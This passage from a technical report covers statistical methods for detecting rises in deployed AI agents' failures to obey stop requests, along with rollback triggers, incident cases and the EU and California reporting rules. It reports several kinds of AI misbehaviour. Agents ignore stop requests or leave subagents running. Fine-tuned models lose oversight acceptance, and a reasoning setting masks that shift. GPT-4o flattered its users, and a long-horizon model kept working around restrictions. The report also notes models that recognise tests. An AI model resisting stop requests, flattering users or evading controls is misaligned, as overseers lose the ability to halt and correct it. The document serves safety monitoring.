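| Test started at release, 0.5% to 1% | 1,220 | 0.6 days | 12 days | 61 days |
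| CUSUM, 0.5% to 1% | 7,100 | 3.6 days | 71 days | About a year |
| CUSUM on raw monitor flags, 0.5% to 1% | 26,500 | 13 days | 9 months | 3.6 years |
| CUSUM, 0.05% to 0.1% | 71,500 | 36 days | 2 years | 10 years |

The third row assumes that the hypothetical monitor has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, so flags rise by only 28% when failures double. If people read every flag, which would take about half an hour a day, and CUSUM counted only the confirmed failures, the delay in detecting a doubling at full traffic would fall from 13 days to 4.4.

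Accepting more false alarms saves much less time, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. With one false alarm every 50 days instead of every 500, CUSUM would detect the doubling only about 14 hours sooner. The size of the rise affects the delay far more. A rise from 0.5% to 0.75% would take about 13 days to detect at full traffic, even with a CUSUM designed for that rise.

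If failures are independent, the CUSUM delays are longer than they need to be, because a threshold of 13.8 would produce a false alarm only about once in 800 million requests. Lowering the threshold to about 7.1 would produce an average of one false alarm per million requests. It would also cut the delay for a doubling to about 3,300 requests, and the delays in the last two rows to roughly 10,000 and 21,000. But failures often cluster, and the lower threshold leaves no margin for that. If the developer allows for clustering by dividing the log ratio by the invented service's design effect of 3.6, every delay becomes 3.6 times as long. The release test then takes about two days, and CUSUM with the higher threshold takes about 13. Waiting to see whether agents resume the stopped work adds up to another day.

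### A version with weaker assumptions

CUSUM requires exact probabilities for the data before and after the change. Shin and colleagues' e-detectors replace the likelihood ratio with the more general e-process, a measure of evidence that corresponds to a gambler's wealth. At every step, a new gambler arrives with £1 and bets against the baseline. While the rate hasn't risen, none of them can expect to make money, so their combined wealth averages at most £1 per gambler. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches £500, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 500 steps. An e-detector is any running statistic with this property. CUSUM is the special case that uses only the richest gambler's wealth.

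The test can update once a day instead of after each stop request, which helps when failures are clustered. Each gambler's money is then multiplied every day by that day's failure rate divided by 0.5%. The bet is fair as long as each day's expected rate, given everything that happened before, is no more than 0.5%. At a threshold of £500, false alarms are at least 500 days apart on average. This guarantee doesn't require failures within a day to be independent, so it holds whether a day's ten failures come from ten users or from one. It would still fail if one bad day made the next more likely to be bad, for example because the same frustrated user came back. If the failure rate doubles, the money doubles each day and the alarm comes after about nine days, compared with 3.6 days in the table.

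A developer who doesn't know how large a rise to expect can average several e-detectors, each tuned to a different size of rise, because the average is also an e-detector. The number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new rates under consideration, according to a review, *Sequential change-point detection* (2022).

Shin and colleagues applied the method to eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team to show how few assumptions it needs. They treated an average margin of −1 point or worse as normal for the team and looked for an improvement to better than +1. They assumed nothing about the distribution of the margins except that none would exceed 80 points. The e-detector was set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it signalled in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

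### Ignoring harmless changes

Most changes in users' habits and tasks don't make agents worse at stopping, so a detector that flagged any change in the messages would raise many useless alarms. The test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore checks only whether a model's average loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. For stop requests, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the non-compliance rate.

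The method computes an upper confidence bound on the old rate and a lower bound on the new one that remains valid however often the developer checks. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. In the invented service, a month of data gave an upper bound of 0.56% on the old rate, and the confidence sequence in the last section reached a lower bound of 0.58% on day four. With no tolerance, the alarm would go off that day. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, it would go off only once the lower bound passed 0.66%.

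The choice of bound matters a lot when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that does not account for the low variance of rare events, would add about 0.55 percentage points to the baseline even after 60,000 requests. The upper bound would then be about 1.05%, so a doubling to 1% would trigger an alarm only by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance for this reason.

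When conditions keep changing, the method tests the average loss since monitoring began, which can hide a late rise. If the rate is 0.5% for 100 days and then doubles, the average takes another 25 days to reach 0.6%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any test detects a rise. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change detection problem, and finds that more harmful shifts are detected sooner.

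Both approaches need true labels for at least some cases, though the labels may arrive late. Amoukou and colleagues proposed a monitoring method that needs no new labels. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the method's limit on false alarms depends on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are difficult to check. For agents, the unlabelled data will also look normal if the new version fails in a way that the monitor can't recognise, such as leaving a subagent running.

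Zhang and colleagues' own method uses prediction-powered inference to estimate the loss from machine labels and a few new true labels each round, then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the machine labels are. Zhang and colleagues found the method more accurate and faster than existing ones in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications. The gain would probably be small for stop requests, because prediction-powered methods help little when failures are rare.

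### Running the old and new versions side by side

In a staged release, or canary test, a small random share of users receives the new version first. Both versions then handle similar traffic over the same period, so the developer is less likely to mistake a change in users' habits for an effect of the update.

The disadvantage is that the new version receives fewer stop requests. The table gives first-order estimates for a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, with the same 5% and 90% limits as before. Here the old version's failures also vary by chance.

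| Users on the new version | Average days to a signal | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 3 | 14 |

Releasing to everyone and testing against a known baseline would produce about six extra failures before the test signaled a rise, so the 5% release doesn't reduce the harm when the failure rate only doubles. It helps much more when the fault is severe and the labels are late. If an update made agents ignore half of all stop requests, a one-day wait for labels would allow about 1,000 failures at full traffic but only 50 at 5%. A sensible plan is to start with 5% for a day or two to catch severe faults, then raise the share quickly to look for smaller rises. The developer should randomly assign users, rather than individual requests, to versions so that a frustrated user's repeated requests all go to the same version.

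Netflix has faced a similar problem with software updates. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that its developers repeatedly ran statistical tests designed to be run only once, which caused too many false alarms. Netflix's new tests stay valid when results are checked continuously. They also compare the whole distribution of a measurement, because an update can leave the average unchanged while making the worst cases worse.

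One test measured the delay between pressing play and the video starting, and detected a slower version after about 65 seconds, at a false alarm limit of 1%. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In a second case, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected a drop in the rate of successful starts within about 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

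A developer is unlikely to notice a rise in stop-request failures that quickly. On 5% of the invented service's traffic, a stop request arrives about every 14 minutes, and at the baseline rate a failure occurs every two days. Lindon and colleagues also warn that their test for event counts assumes a steady pattern of arrivals, which is less plausible when events accumulate slowly. They suggest comparing each version's share of the events instead, as the side-by-side test in the last section does.

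The developer could still use the whole-distribution test on the time between a stop request reaching the model and the agent's last action on the stopped work. This gives a measurement for every stop request, not just the one in 200 that fails. If a new version typically takes 20 seconds to halt instead of five, the test might detect the change well before the failure count rises, though slower stopping needn't mean that more agents disobey.

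Regression adjustment can also shorten a canary test, by using information about each device to explain part of the variation between devices. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that it clearly shortened a test of streaming software. Regression adjustment would probably help less with ignored stop requests, because they are so rare that little about a user predicts them.

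### Does fine-tuning change how a model behaves?

There is good evidence, including several examples summarised by Kaplan, that training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and got misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07% before the training. If failures to stop rose to the same rate, the rise would be obvious in the logs of a large service, but a customer with 20 stop requests a day would see only about one failure a week.

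None of these studies counted ignored stop requests. Kaplan's own study, from October 2026, comes closer because one of its question sets measures "oversight acceptance", meaning whether a model accepts being stopped or modified without claiming a right to refuse. That set contains 30 questions, each in six wordings, and conditional acceptance counts against the model. A second set of the same size tests whether the model declines resources or powers that its task doesn't require, and a third consists of 35 harmful requests.

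Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across versions of the training data. He compared each fine-tuned model with the same model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. Another language model classified the replies.

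He first checked whether the method found changes where there were none. He had every version answer all the questions twice and compared the two sets of answers. The 95% intervals for the difference should exclude zero about 5% of the time by chance. They did so in one of 40 comparisons for oversight acceptance, two of 40 for self-interest and none of 40 for harmful requests. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little came from the classifier, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

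He also calculated the smallest shift that the questions would detect 80% of the time. For oversight acceptance, this was between 5.2 and 11.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest detectable shift would require four times as many questions. Detecting a shift of half a percentage point, the size of the invented service's rise, would require thousands of questions instead of 30.

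Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and the results depended heavily on whether Kaplan switched this reasoning off. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, relative to training on correct advice alone.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Oversight acceptance, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
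| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | −2.8 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −10.1 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −19.7 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −17.2 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable change in self-interest until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Its oversight acceptance fell from 88.5% to 85.8% when all the training answers were harmful, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning off, the same weights gave clearly worse answers on both sets. Readings of the model's internal activations also shifted steadily as the share of harmful answers rose, which supports Kaplan's view that the change was present all along. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off.

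A small amount of reasoning hid most of the effect. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the shift in self-interest fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the shift, but less reliably. The model's reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so it wasn't visibly planning to deceive. Kaplan suggests that training on direct answers mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. Part of the drop may also come from the scale, because nearly all the answers were already acceptable when the model reasoned first.

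Developers should treat a change in the reasoning setting like a model update. Operators often shorten reasoning to save money, and this could raise the failure rate without any change to the weights. Developers should record the setting with each event, start a new test when it changes, and test fine-tuned models under both reasoning settings before release.

It's less clear how far the results apply to stop requests. Kaplan asked models in a chat what they would do, whereas an agent receives a stop request in the middle of a job. Two AI judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. He also used only two small models, and deliberately harmful training data. Most customers will fine-tune on harmless data, and the models trained on correct medical advice didn't clearly become less accepting of oversight. They did refuse fewer harmful requests than the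 original models, by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, but Kaplan hadn't planned that comparison.

### Faster routes

A customer whose agents receive 20 stop requests a day would need two months to learn that a fine-tune had doubled the failure rate, which is too long to wait. To find out sooner, the developer can insert stop requests into recorded production sessions, as it does before a release, and run the old and new versions on them. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% would require roughly 4,700 independent sessions per version, but the developer could run them in an afternoon.

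Replaying situations in which agents often fail would be faster still. If the old version fails 5% of the time in these situations and the new one 10%, Wald's test needs about 115 replays instead of 1,220. However, behaviour in hard cases may not predict behaviour in ordinary ones, and the developer shouldn't report the replay failure rate as the production rate.

The recorded history also comes from the old version, and the new one might have taken different steps that led to a different situation. As with ShutdownMod, a replay with the tools disconnected can't show whether an agent would resume the stopped work later, and a model might recognise the replay as a test. Kaplan recommends drawing questions unpredictably from real use to make tests harder to recognise, though he doesn't test that idea in his experiments.

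The developer can analyse paired runs with the method in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024). The test sends each prompt to both versions of the model and scores the replies from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier replies how to bet on the difference between the versions' scores, and the alarm goes off when an imaginary £1 stake has grown to £20. The developer can set a tolerance so that the test ignores small differences. The test needs only the models' outputs, so a customer or regulator could run it too.

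Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models by fine-tuning them. Using up to 2,000 prompts, their test detected nearly 80% of even the least changed Llama versions, with a false alarm rate below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and all five made its answers more toxic. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, gave more toxic answers than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

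The test often needed only hundreds of prompts, but ignored stop requests are much rarer than the changes it was used to detect. If the failure rate rose from 0.5% to 1%, the test would need about 3,500 paired replays on average, even with the best possible bets. For a rise from 5% to 10%, it would need about 330. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test may miss isolated changes, such as a response to a hidden trigger phrase that none of the prompts contain.

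All these methods test for a kind of failure that someone has already defined. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use one language model to compare paired answers from two versions of a model and propose descriptions of how the versions differ. A second model then uses each description to guess which version wrote each answer to new prompts. The pipeline keeps only the descriptions that pass this check, with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. When the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the method identified the persona in every run. Given paired replies to stop requests, it might report that the new version tends to finish the current file before halting. The developer could then add that failure to the monitor's instructions, but would still need the other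 tests to measure how common it is.

Pooling similar fine-tunes can also help small customers. A hierarchical model assumes that customers' failure rates differ but come from a common distribution, and it uses the whole group's data to make each customer's estimate less noisy. In a hypothetical group, the average rate is 0.5% and the typical spread between customers is 0.25 points. Under a standard model, this group information has about the same weight as 800 earlier requests with four failures. A customer with five failures in 600 requests has a raw rate of 0.83%, and the pooled estimate is (4 + 5) / (800 + 600), or 0.64%.

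Pooling works best when one cause affects the whole group, for example when the developer replaces the base model under 100 customers' fine-tunes. Those fine-tunes together receive 2,000 stop requests a day, so a test started at the switch would detect a doubling of the group's failure rate in under a day. Pooling works badly when a single fine-tune has gone wrong. If one customer's true failure rate is 1%, its pooled estimate after a month would average about 0.71%, because the estimate also reflects the other customers' lower rates. The developer should pool only fine-tunes with similar training data and uses, and replay sessions separately for any customer whose agents could do serious damage.

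## What should trigger a rollback?

A rollback withdraws a new model version and restores the previous one. A signal from a sequential test isn't enough to justify a rollback, because the test only measures how sure the developer can be that the failure rate has risen. The decision also depends on how large the rise is, how much harm each failure does and what would be lost by rolling back.

Suppose an update raises the hypothetical service's non-compliance rate from 0.5% to 0.55%. After about 90 days, the observed rate would typically be three standard errors above the baseline, so the developer could be almost certain that the rate had risen. But the increase is one extra failure a day, and if most failures are a few unwanted spreadsheet edits, it would be a mistake to withdraw a version that is better in other ways.

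Now suppose the agents can send payments, and the first day after an update brings 16 failures instead of the expected 10. Wald's likelihood ratio is 3, far below the boundary of 20. If one update in ten doubles the failure rate, there is about a 25% chance that this one did. That may well justify withdrawing the agents, since they could be sending payments after being told to stop.

### Three kinds of trigger

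A developer could set an absolute limit, for example that no version may stay in use with a failure rate above 1%. Customers can understand such a limit, and the developer can set it before anyone is invested in a particular release. It also catches gradual increases. Four updates that each raise the rate by a fifth would take it from 0.5% to 1.04%, which is over the limit even if no single increase looks alarming.

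An absolute rate is a difficult trigger because it depends on more than the model, including monitor errors and the mix of requests. It can double when a harness starts to catch the easy requests. If the old version is also above the limit, a rollback won't help. The decision can also depend on how the rule is worded. After four days of the invented counts, the 95% confidence sequence for the rate ran from 0.58% to 1.28%. A developer who rolls back only when the rate is clearly above 1% would keep the version, while one who rolls back unless the rate is clearly below 1% would withdraw it. The second rule needs a grace period, because otherwise developers would have to withdraw nearly every new version on its first day.

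A rise over the previous version is a more natural trigger, because the previous version is what a rollback restores. If both versions run side by side and the monitor has the same error rates on both, its errors will distort the comparison less than they distort either version's measured failure rate. But this trigger misses a slow decline across versions unless the developer also keeps one older version as a fixed reference and replays recorded sessions on it. The trigger is better stated in percentage points than as a multiple, because a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% would give the invented service only one extra failure every five days.

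The third kind of trigger is a single severe event, such as an agent deleting a company's only copy of its accounts after the user said "stop". The developer can act on it without estimating the failure rate, and waiting for a second such event would be hard to defend. But one event is weak evidence that the update made agents worse. If one failure in 1,000 is this severe, the old version causes one such event every 100 days on average. The chance of at least one severe event in the week after an update is about 7% if the rate is unchanged and 13% if it has doubled. A developer who rolled back after every such event would do so three or four times a year, even if no update had made agents worse.

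A severe event can reveal a new kind of failure, though, and the developer can quickly check whether it has by replaying the conversation on both the old and new versions. If the new version fails in 60 of 100 replays and the old version fails in 2 of 100, the update is almost certainly responsible. A severe event should therefore trigger immediate restrictions and a replay, but not an automatic rollback. Health officials handled RotaShield similarly, suspending vaccination first and measuring the risk afterwards.

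### Comparing the extra harm with the cost of a rollback

A cost-based rule combines the size of a rise with the uncertainty about it. Let p be the probability that the rate has risen, d the size of the rise, N the number of stop requests expected before engineers can fix the new version, and H the average harm per failure. If the developer leaves the version in place,

expected extra harm = p × d × N × H

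The developer should roll back when this exceeds C, the cost of the rollback. That cost includes staff time, disruption to users and the loss of whatever the new version did better. If the rise is certain (p = 1), the break-even rise is

d = C / (N × H)

Suppose the invented service needs 30 days to prepare a fix and will receive 60,000 stop requests in that time. Each failure does $500 of harm on average, and a rollback costs $60,000. The break-even rise in the failure rate is $60,000 / (60,000 × $500), or 0.2 percentage points. A doubling from 0.5% to 1%, a rise of 0.5 points, would cause 300 extra failures and $150,000 of harm. A 40% probability of a doubling is enough to justify the rollback, because 40% of $150,000 is $60,000.

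If several sizes of rise are possible, the developer can average them, weighted by their probabilities. With a 50% chance of no change, a 30% chance of a rise of 0.25 points and a 20% chance of a rise of 0.5 points, the average rise is 0.175 points, which is just below break-even.

The probability that an update doubled the failure rate depends on both the failure counts and how often updates double it. The table uses invented counts of 14, 17 and 19 failures on the first three days, and assumes that an update either doubles the rate or leaves it unchanged.

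| Share of updates that double the rate | Probability after day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1.5% | 8% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 33% | 92% |
| 1 in 4 | 20% | 60% | 97% |

Few developers will have released enough updates to know which row applies, but in this example the choice of row makes little difference by day three. Clustered failures would weaken the evidence and delay the decision.

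How long a fix takes matters as much as the evidence that failures have risen. If engineers can repair the new version in five days, only 10,000 requests arrive before then, and the failure rate must have risen by 1.2 percentage points for a rollback to break even. Even if the rate had certainly doubled, the extra failures would do $25,000 of harm, which is less than the $60,000 cost of a rollback.

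The 40% threshold applies when the developer must make a final decision now, but usually the developer can wait another day. At a probability of exactly 40%, rolling back and keeping the version each cost $60,000 on average. If the developer waits a day and rolls back only if there are 15 or more failures that day, the average cost falls to about $33,000. Waiting costs less because the extra day adds at most about $5,000 in harm, and one day's count is usually enough to distinguish a rate of 10 failures a day from 20. With these figures, waiting a day is cheaper until the probability reaches about 85%. This assumes that failures are independent, that people can label them within the day, and that money can make up for the harm.

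### When harm is irreversible or hard to price

The answer is very sensitive to the average harm per failure.

| Average harm per failure | Break-even rise | Probability of a doubling that justifies rollback |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2 points | None is high enough |
| $500 | 0.2 points | 40% |
| $1,500 | 0.07 points | 13% |
| $10,500 | 0.01 points | 2% |

Rare disasters can account for most of that average. If one failure in 1,000 costs $1 million and the rest average $500, the average is about $1,500. The developer can't measure this from a month of logs. Even if none of the month's 300 failures was a disaster, by the rule of three up to one failure in 100 could be, which would put the average at about $10,500. The same logs are therefore compatible with acting at a probability of 40% or at 2%. The developer has to judge how bad a failure could be from what its agents can do, as well as from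 what they have done so far.

The $50 row counts only the developer's own losses, such as refunds. The developer pays for the rollback, but users bear most of the harm from failures. If the calculation left out harm to users, a doubling of the failure rate would never justify a rollback.

Some harms have no agreed price, such as the loss of family photographs or the publication of a private message. For these, the developer can calculate what a rollback costs per failure prevented, then judge whether preventing one failure is worth that much. With a 20% chance that the failure rate has doubled, a rollback prevents 60 failures on average, at a cost of $1,000 each. People who disagree about what a lost archive is worth may still agree that it is worth more than $1,000.

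Rolling back on weaker evidence is also sensible when agents can do irreversible harm, such as by permanently deleting data, moving money or publishing things. A developer who rolls back by mistake can release the update again next week, but can't restore a deleted file that had no backup. Taken to the extreme, however, this reasoning would block every update, because none is certain to be safe. The old version does irreversible harm too, so the decision still depends on comparing the two versions' rates.

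### A graded response

Rollback is only one of the options. In the hypothetical scheme below, the likelihood ratio comes from Wald's test, which compares a failure rate of 0.5% with one of 1%. The test uses failures that people have confirmed.

| Response | Trigger | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Ratio above 3, or any severe failure | Start within 2 hours and report within 24 | Duty engineer |
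| Hold the release, so that no more users move to the new version | Ratio above 20, or a late investigation | Act within 1 hour, and review after 3 days | Release manager |
| Restrict permissions, so that agents need approval to delete, pay or send | A severe failure that nobody has explained | Act within 1 hour, and review daily | Head of security |
| Roll back | Expected extra harm exceeds the cost of rollback | Decide within 4 hours and finish within 24 | Head of safety |
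| Stop the service | Severe failures continue after a rollback, or forced stops don't work | 30 minutes | Chief executive, or the duty engineer if the chief executive is out of reach |

Before the release, the developer should name a person and a deputy for each role. Whoever owns the release shouldn't decide whether to roll it back. If an investigation overruns its limit, the hold takes effect without further discussion, so that nobody is tempted to keep investigating instead.

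If failures are independent and the baseline is known, at most one harmless update in three would ever push the ratio above 3, and at most one in 20 would ever push it above 20. Those false-alarm rates seem acceptable for an investigation, which takes a day of someone's time, and for a hold, which delays an update by a few days.

With the invented counts, the ratio reaches 4.4 on day two, and the duty engineer starts to investigate. On day three it reaches 105, and the release manager imposes the hold. If one update in ten doubles the rate, the probability that this one did is now 92%. With 54,000 requests left before the fix, the expected extra harm is about $124,000, so the head of safety should roll back the update.

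The responses needn't come in order. A severe failure can lead to restrictions within an hour of the first report, whatever the ratio is. Restrictions can also make a rollback unnecessary, because they reduce the harm each failure does. If they halved the harm per failure to $250, the break-even rise would double to 0.4 points, and a rollback would be justified only if there were at least an 80% probability that the failure rate had doubled. But users who have to approve every deletion may start approving them without reading the requests.

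Stopping the whole service has its own dangers, since some agents will be halfway through tasks such as moving a database. The developer should plan how agents will reach a safe state, and rehearse the plan.

### What to check before blaming the new version

Four other explanations could account for an apparent rise, and the duty engineer should rule them out first.

A rise in flagged failures may come from a change in the monitor. Running the monitor on the fixed reference set takes minutes and can reveal such a change, and reading the latest flags shows whether the extra ones are real failures. If people have already confirmed every failure in the count, they should still check whether the monitor has become better at finding failures.

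The harness may be faulty. The delivery log will show whether stop requests reached the model late, and sorting failures by harness version and plug-in will show whether they share a source.

The failure rate may have risen because users are sending different requests. Suppose agents ignore 0.3% of requests to stop everything and 1.3% of requests to stop one part of the work. If partial requests grow from 20% to 70% of the total, the overall rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, even though the agents respond to each type as before. The developer can check for this by weighting the new version's failure rates by the old mix of requests, which here gives 0.5% again. Comparing against users still on the old version is a better check, because their requests will have changed too.

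Finally, the old version may be no safer. It may never have run with the current harness, or with the tools that customers have connected since. The engineer can replay the recent failures on it, but should also include ordinary stop requests, because a set containing only the new version's failures will make the old version look safer than it is. The developer should restore the old version for a small share of users first, in case the switch itself causes problems.

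These checks shouldn't delay protection. The release manager can hold the release while they run. Anyone who wants another day for the checks should be able to say how much harm might occur during that day.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard pre-release tests had generally looked good, and so had a small A/B test that compared ratings and usage between users who tried the new version and those who didn't. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results.

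| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the update |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and conclude by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm quickly |
| 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Free users are back on the earlier version |

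The last entry comes from an announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). He said paying users would follow later that day. The episode lasted about five days. The rollback alone took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, so a developer of a large service may not be able to switch back in minutes.

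In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the person who decided or mention a numerical threshold for either the release or the rollback. A threshold on the existing measurements probably wouldn't have helped. One of them was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them, even if it does so by flattering users.

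Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is people's impressions and A/B tests look good. The graded scheme above would need a similar rule. If experienced testers are uneasy about how an agent responds to stop requests, that should be enough to investigate and hold the release, though a rollback would need more evidence.

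The change to the system prompt served the same purpose as restricting permissions, since it reduced the harm while the slower remedy was under way. For stop requests, the developer might add an instruction that stopping takes priority over finishing the task. Such wording has sometimes had a large effect in tests, but the developer should measure whether it works on the version in question.

### The pause of a long-running model

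OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a pause in the internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would have stopped at a technical restriction and gone back to the user, but this one often kept looking for ways around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behaviour.

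Staff noticed the problem because the deployment was limited and monitored. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews the session and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often.

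Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and reviewers judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts. If there had been 30 independent replays with no severe misses, the 95% upper limit on the rate of severe misses in such situations would still be about 10%, by the rule of three. OpenAI also notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

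Limited internal access had resumed several weeks before the July post, and OpenAI reports no serious circumvention since then. It doesn't say when the pause began, how long it lasted or who ordered it. It mentions no numerical threshold for pausing or resuming, although it may have had one it didn't publish.

The trigger seems to have been a handful of serious incidents, with no estimate of a rate. That was reasonable here, because pausing a tool with few users disrupts little and it was hard to say how much harm the tool could do. The April 2025 rollback was also based on people's judgement of behaviour that was easy to see. A rise in ignored stop requests from 0.5% to 1% would be much harder to see, because 99% of requests would still work. A developer who relied on staff to notice a problem could easily miss it.

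### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes monitoring and reporting duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions. Most agents that write code or sort email are probably not in this category.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data is for checking that the system still meets the EU AI Act's requirements, which include a working stop procedure. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

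The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action.

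Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A rollback to protect users may not count as an investigation, but the safe course is to keep an exact copy of the withdrawn model, its harness and its logs, and to tell the authorities promptly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Act's general start date remains 2 August 2026, and the amendment doesn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect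 before those dates. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly.

Under the amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have a separate incident-reporting duty. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73.

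California's *SB 53* requires developers of frontier models, meaning the most powerful general-purpose ones, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include losing control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A report must give the date, briefly describe the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of the model. A pause like OpenAI's could therefore involve a reportable incident even though the public never had access to the model and nobody was hurt, but only if the model's behaviour met one of the law's definitions.

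Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the Californian deadlines in the table below.

| Law | Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days after the provider or user organisation becomes aware of it |
| AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
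| SB 53 | Incident that poses imminent danger | 24 hours |

Outsiders will learn little from the Californian reports. The public can't obtain them through records requests, although the state will publish a report on the incidents starting in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025).

The two articles of the AI Act and SB 53's reporting rules set no numerical limit on how often an AI system may fail and no failure rate at which a developer must roll back. The numbers they do set are deadlines and amounts of harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before SB 53 became law, describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The invented service could double its non-compliance rate, adding ten failures a day costing $500 each, without having to report it under either law, unless one of those failures did serious harm or involved the kind of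 deception that SB 53 covers.
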